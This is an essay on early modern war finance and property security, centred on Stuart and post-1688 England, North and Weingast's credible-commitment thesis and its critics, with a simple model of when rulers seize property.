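# The fiscal-military state: armies paid for by taxpayers and creditors, and the security of property

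## How states paid for war, and why that might protect property

A fiscal-military state is one organised mainly around raising money for war through taxes, debt and a professional revenue service. The term comes from the historian John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989), a study of how Britain paid for its wars between 1688 and 1783. British governments taxed everyday goods such as beer, and they borrowed from investors who trusted Parliament to keep levying the taxes.

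Economists and historians have argued from the British case that a state that needs taxes and loans from property holders (the owners of land, businesses, goods or financial claims) has to respect their rights. This may be called the dependence argument. If it is right, a ruler with a silver mine or an oilfield has less reason to respect owners' rights, as would a government that one day drew its income from artificial intelligence. Historians dispute much of this, including how well Britain fits the argument.

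### What war cost

At least one of Europe's great powers was at war in 95 per cent of the years between 1500 and 1700, according to *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015). Governments regularly spent at least 80 per cent of their budgets on the military, and in wartime this alone often exceeded their entire tax revenue.

War was almost as constant in medieval Europe as in the centuries that followed, but it was far cheaper. Cannon raised the cost. After about 1400, gunners could bring down in hours a wall that had once withstood a year's siege. Italian engineers responded with thick earthen bulwarks faced in brick, which were immensely expensive and also made wars longer, because an army now had to take one strongpoint after another. Soldiers needed drill to use firearms, so rulers began to keep trained troops all year round. Austria's army grew from 9,000 men in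 1550 to 253,000 in 1780. Navies were even more expensive. *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, 2025) cites a 74-gun warship that cost £50,000 to build in 1780, ten times as much as the largest factory in England.

Expensive war pushed only some rulers into building a tax system. Gennaioli and Voth model two rivals who each decide how much to invest in tax collection, and their choices depend on how much money affects who wins. If its effect is small, a rich ruler may well lose to a poor one and has little reason to collect more. Rulers of cohesive countries invest heavily when money matters a great deal, but rulers of divided ones do not try to keep up, because taxing centrally would mean fighting every local lord. In their data on 374 battles, financial resources had a greater effect on who won as the period went on. This matters for property because owners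 have leverage only over a ruler who cannot win without their money.

The change came late in England and was large. O'Brien (2008), in *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*, estimates that just before 1688 the Crown took 3 or 4 per cent of national income in taxes and owed about £2 million. Shortly after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, peacetime tax revenue was about fifteen times larger, although the economy had only tripled, and the national debt was 2.7 times national income.

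### Four ways to pay

The oldest way to pay for war was from the ruler's own estates. Medieval kings met most of their expenses from royal land, forests and mines. This income was an early case of independent revenue, meaning state income that taxpayers, lenders and their representatives cannot withhold. But estates do not grow when a war breaks out, and a king who sells land to pay his soldiers collects less rent the next year. Elizabeth I sold a quarter of the crown lands after her war with Spain, but her successors still inherited large debts. The sale raised £750,000, according to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a widely cited statement of the dependence argument.

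The second way states paid for war was through taxes. Britain's main direct tax in the eighteenth century was the land tax. Each county and town owed a fixed quota, which local notables divided among their neighbours. The relative quotas had hardly changed since the Middle Ages. Ministers in London never learned what individual taxpayers were worth, and O'Brien thinks taxpayers insisted on this.

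Most of the money came from taxes on goods. Customs are taxes on goods entering or leaving the country, while an excise is a tax on particular goods, collected inside the country from makers or sellers. The distinction was not strict in practice, since officials charged both on imported tea and charged customs on English coal. Together with stamp duties, a charge on documents, these indirect taxes brought in about three-quarters of British tax revenue over the century after 1713. Buyers paid them through the price of goods such as beer, and officials did not need to ask what anyone earned.

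Taxes come in slowly and soldiers want their pay at once, so every state at war also borrowed. Rulers could take short loans against the next year's taxes. Britain specialised in funded debt, which is long-term public debt with interest paid from a named tax. The historian Lawrence Stone, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1990, cites a calculation that loans covered up to 75 per cent of the cost of Britain's wars between 1702 and 1783. Borrowing postponed taxes but did not replace them, and interest and repayment took 24 per cent of tax receipts around 1700 and about 60 per cent after the Napoleonic Wars.

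The remaining way to pay for war was seizure. Armies seized property abroad whenever they could, and Frederick the Great of Prussia covered between a third and a half of his costs in the Seven Years' War from Saxony and other territory he occupied. At home, a ruler could confiscate goods, force subjects to lend, or refuse to repay loans. Default counts as seizure because a lender's claim on the state is property, just as a field is.

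### Brewer's concept and its critics

Until the 1970s historians tended to describe eighteenth-century England as a lightly governed country, with a tiny bureaucracy and a small, closely watched army. In his review of Brewer's book, Stone asked how Britain could then have beaten France in one war after another, when France had between three and five times its population and about twice its output. Brewer found the explanation in the tax offices, which those who thought the state weak had not examined. After 1660 a handful of reforming officials built a revenue service that collected Parliament's taxes well enough to support a huge permanent debt at low interest.

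The concept spread quickly. Christopher Storrs and his contributors applied it to Russia, France, Savoy and the Habsburg lands in *The Fiscal-Military State in Eighteenth-Century Europe* (2009). Stone admired the book but called its central term a "meaningless tautology", because every state has raised taxes and fought wars. He preferred "warfare-welfare state", since English local authorities also spent about 1 per cent of national product on poor relief. His complaint is fair if the term is taken literally, but it is weaker against the full definition. That definition includes permanent debt and salaried tax collectors, and many kings fought wars without them.

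Pincus and Robinson (2016), in *Wars and State-Making Reconsidered*, call "fiscal-military state" a misnomer for Britain in particular. By the figures they collect, war around 1700 took over three-quarters of revenue in France, more than 80 per cent in the Dutch Republic, 88 per cent in Denmark, 90 per cent in Russia and 93 per cent in Austria. In Britain, by contrast, about 35 per cent of expenditure in the 1720s went on social or economic purposes, and later governments paid for Scottish linen, for settlers in Georgia and Nova Scotia, and for hurricane relief in Barbados and Jamaica.

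But the 35 per cent figure comes from the 1720s, which were mostly peaceful, and it leaves out interest and repayments on debt from earlier wars. In major wars, by Brewer's own count, current military spending alone made up between 61 and 74 per cent of total spending. Britain probably focused less on war than Russia or Austria did. Whether it was a fiscal-military state at all depends largely on whether the debt counts as war spending, and it seems hard to count it as anything else.

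Other critics accept the concept but dispute parts of the history. O'Brien objects to accounts that begin with the revolution of 1688, including Brewer's and North and Weingast's. Parliament had conceded the principle of an excise during the Civil War of the 1640s, and by the early 1680s the Crown's own officials had taken over collection from the private syndicates that used to lease it. Brewer had treated the excise as a tax on domestic production, which would put overseas trade at around 30 per cent of indirect taxation by the early nineteenth century. Dal Bó and colleagues used the revenue ledgers to separate home-produced goods from imports and exports, and found that overseas trade accounted for more than half.

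Peter Wilson and his team at the University of Oxford question whether war-making should be treated as a purely national matter. According to their project's summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, states rarely obtained everything they needed for war from their own populations, and they drew on allies, neutrals and sometimes enemies. Many of Britain's creditors were Dutch, so the people who might have had leverage over the British state included overseas merchants and foreign investors as well as English landowners.

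### The dependence argument, step by step

Property owners want a state strong enough to keep out invaders and put down thieves, but a state that strong can also take their property. Markets therefore need a political foundation that limits the state's ability to confiscate wealth, as Weingast (1995) argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*.

A ruler may see the point of promising restraint, since owners who feel safe invest more and pay more tax. But the ruler is most tempted to break that promise after they have invested. North and Weingast use a loan as an example. The king promises to return the money with interest on a certain date, but once he has it, he can keep it unless something stops him.

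Owners need a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the person making it would lose by breaking it or cannot break it. The dependence argument relies on the first reason. A king who cheats his lenders or plunders his taxpayers will later want another loan or need another grant, and the lenders or the taxpayers' representatives can refuse. If he would lose more from these refusals than he would gain from the seizure, owners can believe his promise regardless of his character.

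North and Weingast accept this reasoning but doubt that it is enough. They point to two situations in which it fails. One is a war for survival, when a ruler who may not last the year cares little about his credit in ten years. The other is the arrival of a new source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich military order, in similar circumstances. Dependence had protected these lenders only until the king could replace them. North and Weingast therefore emphasize the second kind of reason, institutions that leave the ruler unable to break his word, which they believe England acquired after 1688.

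### A simple model

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how both failures work. Let S be the ruler's one-off gain from seizing property, and let L be the money owners would then withhold each year. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the ruler puts on next year relative to this one.

A ruler who seizes gains S now and loses L in every year that follows. Next year's loss counts as dL today, the loss in the year after as d²L, and so on, and the whole series adds up to dL/(1−d). The ruler therefore keeps the promise if

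S ≤ dL/(1−d).

| Situation | S | L | d | dL/(1−d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, no other income | 10 | 3 | 0.8 | 12 | Property is safe |
| War makes the future count for less | 10 | 3 | 0.7 | 7 | The ruler seizes |
| Other income reduces what owners can withhold | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | The ruler seizes |

Small changes in these values can make property unsafe. With S at 10 and L at 3, property is safe only while d stays above about 0.77. With S still at 10 and d at 0.8, it is safe only while owners can withhold at least 2.5 a year. Each new loan also raises S, the amount a default would save, so borrowing makes default more attractive unless L rises too. By this arithmetic, a debt of 2.7 times national income should have constantly tempted the government to default.

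In the third row, silver or oil reduces L only if the king uses the new money to tax and borrow less at home. A king who receives treasure from abroad but still collects 3 a year from his subjects still has 3 a year to lose. Another assumption in the model is that owners act together and never relent. A lender who refuses achieves nothing if another lends instead. This is a reason to think that taxpayers with an assembly, which can stop a whole tax with a single vote, are better placed to withhold money than scattered creditors.

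L leaves out some large costs of seizure. Courts can void a seizure if the ruler cannot dismiss the judges. Voters can remove a government that seizes property, although voters who own little may prefer one that does. Subjects can also revolt, a threat to which North and Weingast give real weight because later English kings knew that Parliament's supporters had dethroned Charles I and James II. These costs add to L, so property could be safe even where L is zero. A state with ample independent revenue therefore has one less reason for restraint, but may still have other reasons.

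The model also treats every pound as equally valuable to the ruler, though a pound matters far more to a king who cannot pay his army than to one with a full treasury. Owners who withhold taxes to deter seizure can therefore make it more likely. North and Weingast concede that when Parliament refused grants to the early Stuart kings, it worsened the Crown's financial trouble and intensified the Crown's search for other income, including through seizure. O'Brien likewise observes that predation on private property could result when a state failed to secure compliance with taxes it needed. If so, independent revenue has two opposite effects, and the inequality captures only the first. A ruler who has such revenue loses less by seizing property, but also has less reason to seize it.

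## The Stuart kings' search for money outside Parliament

The Stuarts ruled England from 1603 to 1688, except during the republic of the 1650s. For much of that time they tried to manage without Parliament's grants. People expected a king in peacetime to "live on his own", running the government like a large household on income from his estates and customary dues. He was to ask Parliament for taxes only for exceptional needs, usually a war. Customs duties were also supposed to require Parliament's grant, but the Stuarts, particularly Charles I, went on collecting them without its consent.

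James I's own revenues did not quite cover his spending in 1617, to judge by the royal accounts that North and Weingast reproduce. He received £450,000 and spent £486,000. Customs and "impositions", which were extra duties on trade that Parliament had not voted, brought in £190,000. Wardship and similar feudal rights brought in £180,000, and the crown lands £80,000.

James sold crown lands to cover even moderate shortfalls, such as £36,000. These lands had supplied about half of royal revenue when he came to the throne. He sold another quarter of them, and Charles I sold the rest.

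Taxes on trade more than made up for the lost rents. Collegiate Academy's *Government and law* (2020), a textbook chapter, puts royal income at £350,000 a year in 1603 and £1,000,000 by the later 1630s, as these taxes replaced income from land. North and Weingast think the higher duties of the 1630s nearly made Charles I solvent, and that solvency would have let him rule without Parliament permanently.

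### Loans, monopolies and the merchants' bullion

In the meantime, James I and Charles I took money where they could, including through forced loans from subjects who had money to lend. Because these were nominally loans, the kings did not need Parliament's consent. James raised £111,891 this way in 1604–05, promising to repay it in a year, and still owed £20,363 of it at the end of 1609. Those who lent him nearly £100,000 in 1617 were not repaid until 1628, after his death. Charles raised another forced loan in 1626 and imprisoned the leading refusers or conscripted them for service abroad.

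The Crown also sold monopolies. Patents had originally protected new inventions, but the Stuarts sold them for existing trades, such as soap and starch. The buyer gained the sole right to a business in which others had already invested. North and Weingast argue that this was worse for the existing makers than a 100 per cent tax on profits, because they lost the value of their past investment as well as their future earnings. Suppliers and customers also suffered. The Crown's best targets were profitable trades whose owners were not among the king's supporters.

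Under an old right called purveyance, royal agents bought goods at well below the market price, which cost the sellers about £40,000 a year in the 1620s. Under wardship, the Crown managed the estate of an heir who was still a child, and it sometimes took the estate's full value. People who bought favours from the king could also lose out. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

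In 1640, Charles I seized £130,000 of the bullion that London merchants kept in the Tower for safety. According to the historian Christopher Hill, whom North and Weingast quote, many merchants went bankrupt as a result.

Some law favored property owners, but it did not help them much. Common-law judges had ruled against the sale of monopolies, and Parliament prohibited monopolies in 1624. But the king could still issue rules by proclamation and enforce them through the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse other courts' judgments in cases about his powers. He also paid the judges and could dismiss them. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke for ruling against him, and Charles did the same to Chief Justice Crew.

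The quarrel between Crown and Parliament ended in civil war. North and Weingast doubt that the king's opponents would have won if Charles, like the kings of France and Spain, had had a standing army to put down the first rising.

### The Stop of the Exchequer

Parliament restored the monarchy in 1660 and replaced the old feudal dues with taxes that it estimated would give Charles II £1.2 million a year. William Shaw, who edited the Treasury's records, calculates in British History Online's *Introduction* (1908) that they produced only £800,000 to £900,000, and that even the full sum would not have covered the cost of government in peacetime. One of the ways Parliament helped was to let the king sell more of his own rents, for about £700,000. Shaw takes Charles's side throughout and thinks default was inevitable. The shortfall he calculates doesn't depend on his sympathies, although a more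 frugal king might have delayed the default.

Charles filled the gap by borrowing, mainly from the goldsmith bankers of London. They took deposits at 6 per cent, repayable on demand or within a few days, and lent the money to the Crown on the security of the customs, the excise or the hearth tax (a charge on fireplaces). The Treasury entered each loan in a register and repaid lenders in the order their loans were entered. From 1667 it also gave them paper orders for repayment, which a holder could sign over to someone else.

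The orders worked so well that the Treasury began to issue them even when nobody had lent it anything. It gave them to departments instead of cash, and an official such as the treasurer of the navy would pay his suppliers with them or sell them to a banker. These orders were sound only if some revenue was free to meet them when they fell due, but by 1671 the Treasury had already pledged its main taxes for a year or more ahead.

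At the start of 1672 the king was fitting out a fleet to attack the Dutch, and the bankers refused to lend him more. On 2 January he suspended payment on the orders for twelve months, which let taxes due to the bankers go to the navy as they came in. In December he extended this suspension, the Stop, to May 1673. He did not need to renew it after that, because the taxes that backed the orders had come in and he had spent them. *Politics, Popery, and Property* (1990), a comment on North and Weingast, accepts that the Stop's link with the Dutch war fits their claim that rulers at war care less about their future credit.

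The suspended debt came to nearly £1.2 million, more than a year of the Crown's ordinary revenue. By 1677, with unpaid interest, the Crown owed £416,724 to Sir Robert Vyner, the largest creditor, and £295,994 to Edward Backwell. Much of this was their customers' money. For a few days the bankers also stopped paying out merchants' current cash, so merchants could not settle their bills or clear their ships at the custom house. The king then summoned the bankers and told them to resume. Some depositors sued, and a goldsmith named Gilbert Whitehall was in prison over one such debt thirteen years later. Bishop Burnet, a contemporary, wrote that the Stop broke the bankers. Shaw found no immediate bankruptcies, but Backwell failed in 1682 and Vyner in 1684.

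Charles still paid some of his creditors. He honoured the advances from the syndicates that leased the collection of taxes. In the following six months he repaid about £45,000 to private lenders, many of whom had lent small sums, and another £33,000 to people who had lent on the security of the subsidy, a tax Parliament had recently granted. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that investors remembered that the king had defaulted on loans he contracted alone but not on those Parliament had authorised.

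Part of the reason was legal, since the Act that granted the subsidy entitled anyone who held an order on it to payment, and withholding the money would have broken the law. A pamphleteer on the bankers' side argued that an Act of 1667 gave them the same protection in the same words, but the government did not treat them as protected. Charles probably had a political reason as well. He told the bankers that he would repay them from his own revenue or from whatever Parliament gave him at its next session, and he could hardly expect much from Parliament if he had just broken its Act.

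He never repaid the principal. Interest payments began in 1675, three years late, and in 1677 he granted the bankers annuities of 6 per cent, about £79,000 a year in all. Payments became irregular after 1680 and stopped after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament diverted the money to a war with France. The bankers sued and won in the House of Lords in 1700, but Parliament offered them only 3 per cent, starting in December 1705, and nothing for the interest they had missed since 1680. Parliament's members were property holders themselves, but they treated the bankers, who had lent to the king without Parliament's authority, almost as badly as the king had.

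### James II's revenue and his army

James II began his reign in 1685 with the money his brother, Charles II, had lacked. His only Parliament voted unanimously to give him Charles's taxes for life, without asking what the government cost. Within weeks it added duties on wine, vinegar, tobacco and sugar for eight years, and on linen, silk and brandy for five. Officials later put the total at £1.9 million a year, according to Shaw's *Introduction* to the records of the reign on British History Online. Cox puts the terminable share, the discounted part of state income that Parliament could end, at only about 7 per cent.

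Before Parliament granted him the taxes for life, James told the French ambassador that if it limited them to a term of years, he would dismiss it and keep collecting them by force. He also asked Louis XIV for a subsidy to strengthen his position. Louis had already sent him about £40,000.

A rebellion that summer gave James a reason to enlarge the army. In November he told Parliament that the army's cost had more than doubled and asked for money to maintain it. Although the Commons knew by then that his income was close to £2 million and that the government needed no more than £1.3 million, they settled on a grant of £700,000. But James had kept Catholic officers who had not taken the religious test required by law, and when the Lords prepared to debate the matter, he sent both Houses home. He lost the grant, and that Parliament never sat again.

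He could afford the loss, partly because trade had grown. Army spending rose from about £236,000 a year in the winter of 1684–85 to £547,000 in the year from Easter 1687. Shaw's figures allow a rough comparison of the extra cost with the extra income.

| Change | Pounds a year |
|---|---|
| Extra spending on the army, 1684–85 to 1687–88 | 311,000 |
| Growth of the existing customs, 1685 to 1687 | 99,000 |
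| Growth of the excise, 1685 to 1687 | 57,000 |
| Yield of the new duties voted in 1685 | 415,000 |

At its highest, the growth in the old customs would have paid for a little under a third of the enlargement. Some of that growth came from Parliament lifting a ban on French wine, and most of the growth disappeared in 1688, when receipts fell back to £551,000. The new duties alone were enough to pay for the whole increase. In the year from Easter 1687, James paid £282,000 to earlier lenders and borrowed £215,000, so he was not running the army on credit either. He needed no new grants after 1685 because that year's grants had been so large.

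Independent revenue can come from taxes as well as from natural resources. James's income came from ordinary taxes on drinkers, smokers and importers. It became independent once Parliament granted it to him for life, because members then had almost nothing left to refuse him.

### Insecure property or an insecure Parliament

North and Weingast argue that property was insecure under the Stuarts because a Crown short of money rewrote its subjects' rights whenever it had to, and owners could not rely on its promises. Cox thinks the main danger was to Parliament, because nobody could believe the king's promise to respect it. The Stuarts usually kept to the letter of the law but tried to escape Parliament's control by filling it with their supporters or not calling it. They could also try to crush it by force.

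Before 1640, the threat to property is hard to separate from the threat to Parliament's control of taxation. When a merchant paid an imposition, he lost money and Parliament lost its say over taxation. The soap makers and the owners of the bullion would have had a grievance under any constitution, so North and Weingast's argument seems to me too well supported to set aside for these years.

Cox's reading fits the 1680s better. For more than three months in 1685 James collected the customs and excise before any Act entitled him to them, and the merchants paid without protest. But his treatment of elections alarmed the country. Charles II and James withdrew the charters of many boroughs and issued new ones that favoured their own supporters. Of the 104 members those boroughs returned in the mid-1680s, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the Crown. North and Weingast themselves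 call this by far the most important royal encroachment of the period after 1660.

Poverty accounts for much of the difference between the early Stuarts and James II. The kings who sold monopolies, delayed repaying forced loans and stopped the Exchequer could not pay their bills. James II had nearly £2 million a year and little need to seize private bullion. The seizures before 1672 are therefore weak evidence about what a rich and independent state would do. If anything, they suggest that Parliament made property less safe by keeping the Crown short of money.

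James fits such a state better, although he reigned for less than four years. He spent his money on soldiers and on governing without Parliament, and he did not return to selling soap monopolies. But he paid the bankers only part of the interest they were due. The excise accounts in British History Online's *Introduction, Part 2* record about £16,000 of interest paid to them and their assignees in the year to June 1686, and about £13,000 in each of the next two years, out of the £79,000 due.

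Charles had stopped paying because he was short of money, but James had the money and still left four-fifths of the interest unpaid. The bankers could not make him pay, because other people were willing to lend to him on the new linen duty, and the Act that created the duty authorised those loans. James was rich enough not to need new seizures, but his wealth gave him no reason to make good an old one. A revolt ended his reign in 1688, after he had turned on his own supporters and driven them to join the opposition.

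## The settlement of 1689–1694

James II could govern without Parliament because its members had voted him most of his taxes for life. They did not do the same for William of Orange, the Dutch leader whose invasion drove James out. William took the throne in 1689 jointly with his wife Mary, James's daughter, in what historians call the Glorious Revolution. He wanted English money for a war against Louis XIV of France. Parliament paid for the war, which lasted until 1697, but made William ask for the money repeatedly.

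### Taxes with an expiry date

Parliament granted William the customs revenue twice for six months, and later for one year, four years and five years. Customs were more than a fifth of his income, as Cox points out, so he would always lose that income on a set date unless he agreed terms with Parliament. The Bill of Rights, the 1689 Act that set limits on the Crown, also made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it, as James had done after his brother's death.

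These dates are probably why Parliament has met every year since 1689, because no law of that year required annual meetings. Pincus and Robinson point out in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* that the revolutionaries asked only for "frequent" Parliaments, and that a statute of Edward III's reign had called for one every year. Kings had ignored that statute. After 1689 sessions lasted 112 days on average, almost twice as long as before the Revolution.

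Members also stated more often, and in more detail, what the money was for, a practice known as appropriation. Cox returns to it in *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, the opening chapter of a later book, which describes England's first annual statutory budget for the armed forces. If Parliament failed to renew the budget, the government could no longer legally spend anything on them. Other Acts forbade the king to keep an army without Parliament's consent.

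The Commons set up a commission of accounts in 1691 to find out where the money went. Pincus and Robinson list earlier attempts at oversight in 1624, 1644 and 1667, so North and Weingast are mistaken in calling this kind of audit a right Parliament had never held before. After 1689, however, members could act on what they found.

Members of Parliament had several ways to punish misspending, but most were bad. Removing a king was dangerous, and cutting off his taxes in wartime might lose the war. Over the next two decades they settled on punishing ministers. The king could act only on advice, some minister had to answer for each piece of advice, and Parliament could withhold money until the king dismissed a minister it had censured. The threat usually worked, so members seldom had to carry it out. Cox follows earlier historians in treating the Earl of Sunderland's forced resignation in 1697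 as the end of the older system, in which courtiers managed Parliament from behind the throne. Ministers did not gain the sole right to propose new spending until 1706, so this part of the settlement was far from complete in 1694.

### Consent to new debt

Taxes that expire give Parliament little control over a king who can borrow instead. The Commons had resolved in 1682 that anyone who lent to the Crown without Parliament's authority was its enemy. William resisted a similar demand for four years. He gave way in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire.

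Parliament made the change without announcing it in a statute, by writing the terms for borrowing, often with a limit, into the Acts that granted taxes. It had done this occasionally under Charles II and James II, and did so in most such Acts after the Revolution. One Act of 1689 allowed people to lend up to £370,000 on the tax it created, at no more than 6 per cent, with interest paid every three months. Those who lent within the limit received a tally (a wooden receipt) and an order for repayment. Cox notes that anyone could still lend the king money beyond the limit, but such lenders received neither document and had to wait for repayment behind everyone who had them.

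### The Bank of England

The government raised its first large long-term loans in 1693 and early 1694, at 14 per cent. That money was soon spent, and for the next loan, of £1.2 million, ministers offered subscribers 8 per cent and the right to form a company, the Bank of England, which could issue banknotes up to the amount they had lent. According to Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, the right to issue banknotes was valuable enough to make lenders accept the lower rate. The organisers had feared a slow response, but investors took up a third of the loan on the first day and another third over the next two days.

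Parliament did not want the king to have a private banker, so it barred the Bank from lending to him or buying crown land without Parliament's consent. Later it exempted the Bank from tax, promised not to create a rival bank of issue, and extended the charter. The Bank also came to handle a growing share of the payments due to the government.

The Bank of England gave the government's lenders a way to retaliate. The goldsmiths whom Charles II stopped paying in 1672 could do little except sue. If William III's ministers stopped paying interest, the Bank could withhold money they expected from other loans. But Parliament had created the Bank by statute and could abolish it the same way, so the lenders' protection depended on their support in Parliament.

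### How much of the king's income Parliament could stop

Cox measures the change with a formula for the terminable share:

T(1+r)⁻ⁿ / (P+T)

T is the yearly income that Parliament can end, and n is the number of years until it can do so. P is the yearly income that the monarch holds permanently. The discount rate, r, is how much less a loss matters to the monarch for each year it is delayed. Cox sets r at 10 per cent, so a loss of £100 counts as about £91 if it is a year away and £47 if it is eight years away.

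William and Mary's income, excluding loans, averaged £2,897,777 a year between November 1688 and September 1691. Cox counts £691,836 of this as permanent, although they had almost no permanent income in their first two years. The remainder, T, is £2,205,941. He sets n at one year, which again favours the monarchs, since the first customs grants ran for six months.

2,205,941 ÷ 1.1 = 2,005,401

2,005,401 ÷ 2,897,777 = 0.69

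The terminable share was about 69 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for James, whose only terminable taxes were extra duties with five or eight years to run.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. War taxes, which were bound to be temporary, swelled William's income. If his total had been James's £1.9 million, with the same permanent income, William's share would have been 58 per cent. Cox also values James's extra duties by what they yielded in 1689–91, when war disrupted trade. Valued at the £415,000 a year they brought in for James, they put James's share at between 10 and 14 per cent. With both changes, the gap shrinks from tenfold to between four- and sixfold, which still left William in a very different bargaining position from James.

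William gave up independence and received far more money. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. By 1695 they had more than doubled, and by 1700 they had tripled. The increase is only a little over double when measured against James's income of nearly £2 million, and the war explains much of the urgency. But Charles II had also fought wars, and he had not persuaded Parliament to pay on anything like this scale. Cox argues that members granted more because they could now see how the money was spent and cut it off if they disapproved.

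### What North and Weingast claimed

North and Weingast argue that the settlement made property secure because it stopped the king from breaking his word on his own. He now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth, to change the terms of a loan or a tax. He could no longer make law by proclamation or dismiss judges who ruled against him. Because more people had to agree before the government could break a promise, it was more likely that one of them would refuse.

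William also had reasons to accept the arrangement. Parliament had already dethroned two kings. It also agreed to give him enough money to govern and fight, so he had less reason than the early Stuarts to seize property.

Their main evidence comes from lending. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. Borrowing so much more would normally raise the interest rate, but the rate on long-term loans fell.

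| Date of loan | Amount (£) | Interest (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | 723,394 | 14.0 |
| March 1694 (Bank of England) | 1,200,000 | 8.0 |
| April 1697 | 1,400,000 | 6.3 |
| July 1698 | 2,000,000 | 8.0 |
| March 1707 | 1,155,000 | 6.25 |
| July 1721 | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| May 1731 | 800,000 | 3.0 |

North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as much less risky. They extend this conclusion from public debt to private property because private finance also grew. Trading in short-dated securities, for example, rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. This second inference is much weaker than the first, because a government can pay its bondholders on time while treating other owners badly, and may even take from those owners to pay the bondholders.

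### Why Parliament did not become the new predator

A Parliament strong enough to restrain the king could also have robbed property owners itself. North and Weingast raise this problem and admit that Parliament's motives were "no more lofty" than the Crown's. They answer mainly that no one body could act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant it, and the Lords had to assent. Someone who wanted a monopoly at other people's expense had once needed the king's favour, but now also had to win over a legislature full of rival interests, and the monopoly had to survive in courts that the government did not control.

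They add that Parliament had dismantled the royal machinery for regulating trade in 1641, and that the dominant party, the commercially minded Whigs, did not want to rebuild it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Brewer's account of the growing excise service, although excisemen collected taxes rather than granting monopolies.

The division of powers gave some protection, but mostly to owners with friends in one of the three bodies. The bankers ruined by Charles II won their case in the Lords in 1700, but Parliament still halved their interest. North and Weingast themselves note that the Crown weakened in the later eighteenth century, and so did the check on Parliament. Because Parliament met every year, it could also rewrite property rights every year. For this reason the historian Julian Hoppit, cited in Hodgson's *1688 and all that* (2016), argues that property was no more secure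 after the Revolution than before it.

### A veto over borrowing

Cox agrees with North and Weingast that the settlement made the Crown's promises more believable, but disagrees about how. They think Parliament gained a veto over default, while Cox thinks it gained a veto over new debt and that a veto over default was often logically impossible.

Suppose the government owes £100,000 a year in interest, secured on a tax that brings in only £70,000. To find the missing £30,000 it needs a new tax, which king, Lords and Commons must all approve. If any of them vetoes it, nothing changes and the government defaults on part of the interest. Extra vetoes therefore protect lenders against a deliberate decision to cheat them, but not against a shortfall in revenue. They may make a shortfall worse for lenders, since more people can block the new tax. Such shortfalls were common in the 1690s, and in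 1698 Parliament had to create a separate fund to cover them.

Parliament had its own reasons for wanting control of new loans. If William could borrow freely, he could spend the money without appropriation or audit, and he would have less to fear from losing a tax. He could also run up a debt and then force members to either raise taxes to repay it or let the country default.

The settlement benefited lenders because long-term debt requires someone who can raise more taxes years later if the original ones bring in too little. Stuart kings could not do that alone, so people lent to them only for short periods or under compulsion. Once Parliament had authorised a loan, lenders could reasonably expect Parliament to raise the money to pay them.

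By Cox's figures, the loans Parliament authorised each year averaged 5.3 per cent of Crown income under James and 74.8 per cent in the first three years of William and Mary. James's figure comes from a single Act of 1685, for £400,000, averaged over four years. War does not account for the whole rise, because the share was still 46.4 per cent in 1699–1700, when the country was at peace, and Parliament had authorised no loans during Charles II's Dutch war of 1672–74.

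Funded debt was zero until 1693. It reached £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. The 1695 figure equals the Bank's loan, so the series apparently leaves out the loans at 14 per cent. Total debt was nearly £17 million in 1697, so William paid for most of his war with other kinds of borrowing, much of it short-term. Funded debt grew most during the next war, more than ten years after the settlement. Until the late 1740s, the government owed over 90 per cent of it to three chartered companies: the Bank, the New East India Company and the South Sea Company. The change therefore began with large, organised lenders who received privileges in return, and it is weaker evidence of how far ordinary savers trusted Parliament's promises.

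### The dispute over interest rates

Critics of North and Weingast say that lenders took a long time to charge the new regime less, as they should have done if they trusted it. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that gave property less protection. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

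Stephan Epstein, as Cox reports, argued that English interest rates fell after 1700 because the country belatedly adopted financial techniques that its rivals had used for generations. In the early 1690s the English Crown still paid 10 per cent on short-term loans, while the Dutch Republic paid between 3 and 3.75 per cent on long-term ones, Venice 4 or 5, France 5, and Habsburg Austria 5 or 6.

Cox replies to Epstein that ignorance of technique did not hold England back. William came from the Netherlands and knew how long-term debt worked, but he had none until 1693 because he would not accept Parliament's terms. This argument explains the delay convincingly, but it does not account for the French rate of 5 per cent, which shows that a king without an English-style Parliament could borrow cheaply, at least for a time.

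Cox replies to Sussman and Yafeh that the interest rate is the wrong measure. Lenders who distrust a government seldom just charge it more, because higher interest makes default more tempting. They lend less, lend for a shorter time, or refuse to lend. If nobody will give a government a twenty-year loan, historians have no twenty-year interest rate to record, so the first recorded rate may be high even though the government's credit has improved. The cost of long-term loans then fell from 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699, and the cost of short-term loans went from 10 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent.

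This reply successfully defends part of the thesis, because it explains why the amount of lending matters, and English borrowing clearly did grow. But the amount also depends on how much a government wants to borrow, and William wanted to borrow a great deal. The short-term comparison also starts from a figure of 10 per cent that dates from the early 1690s, after the Revolution, so it can show that credit improved after the bargain of 1693 but not that it improved in 1689.

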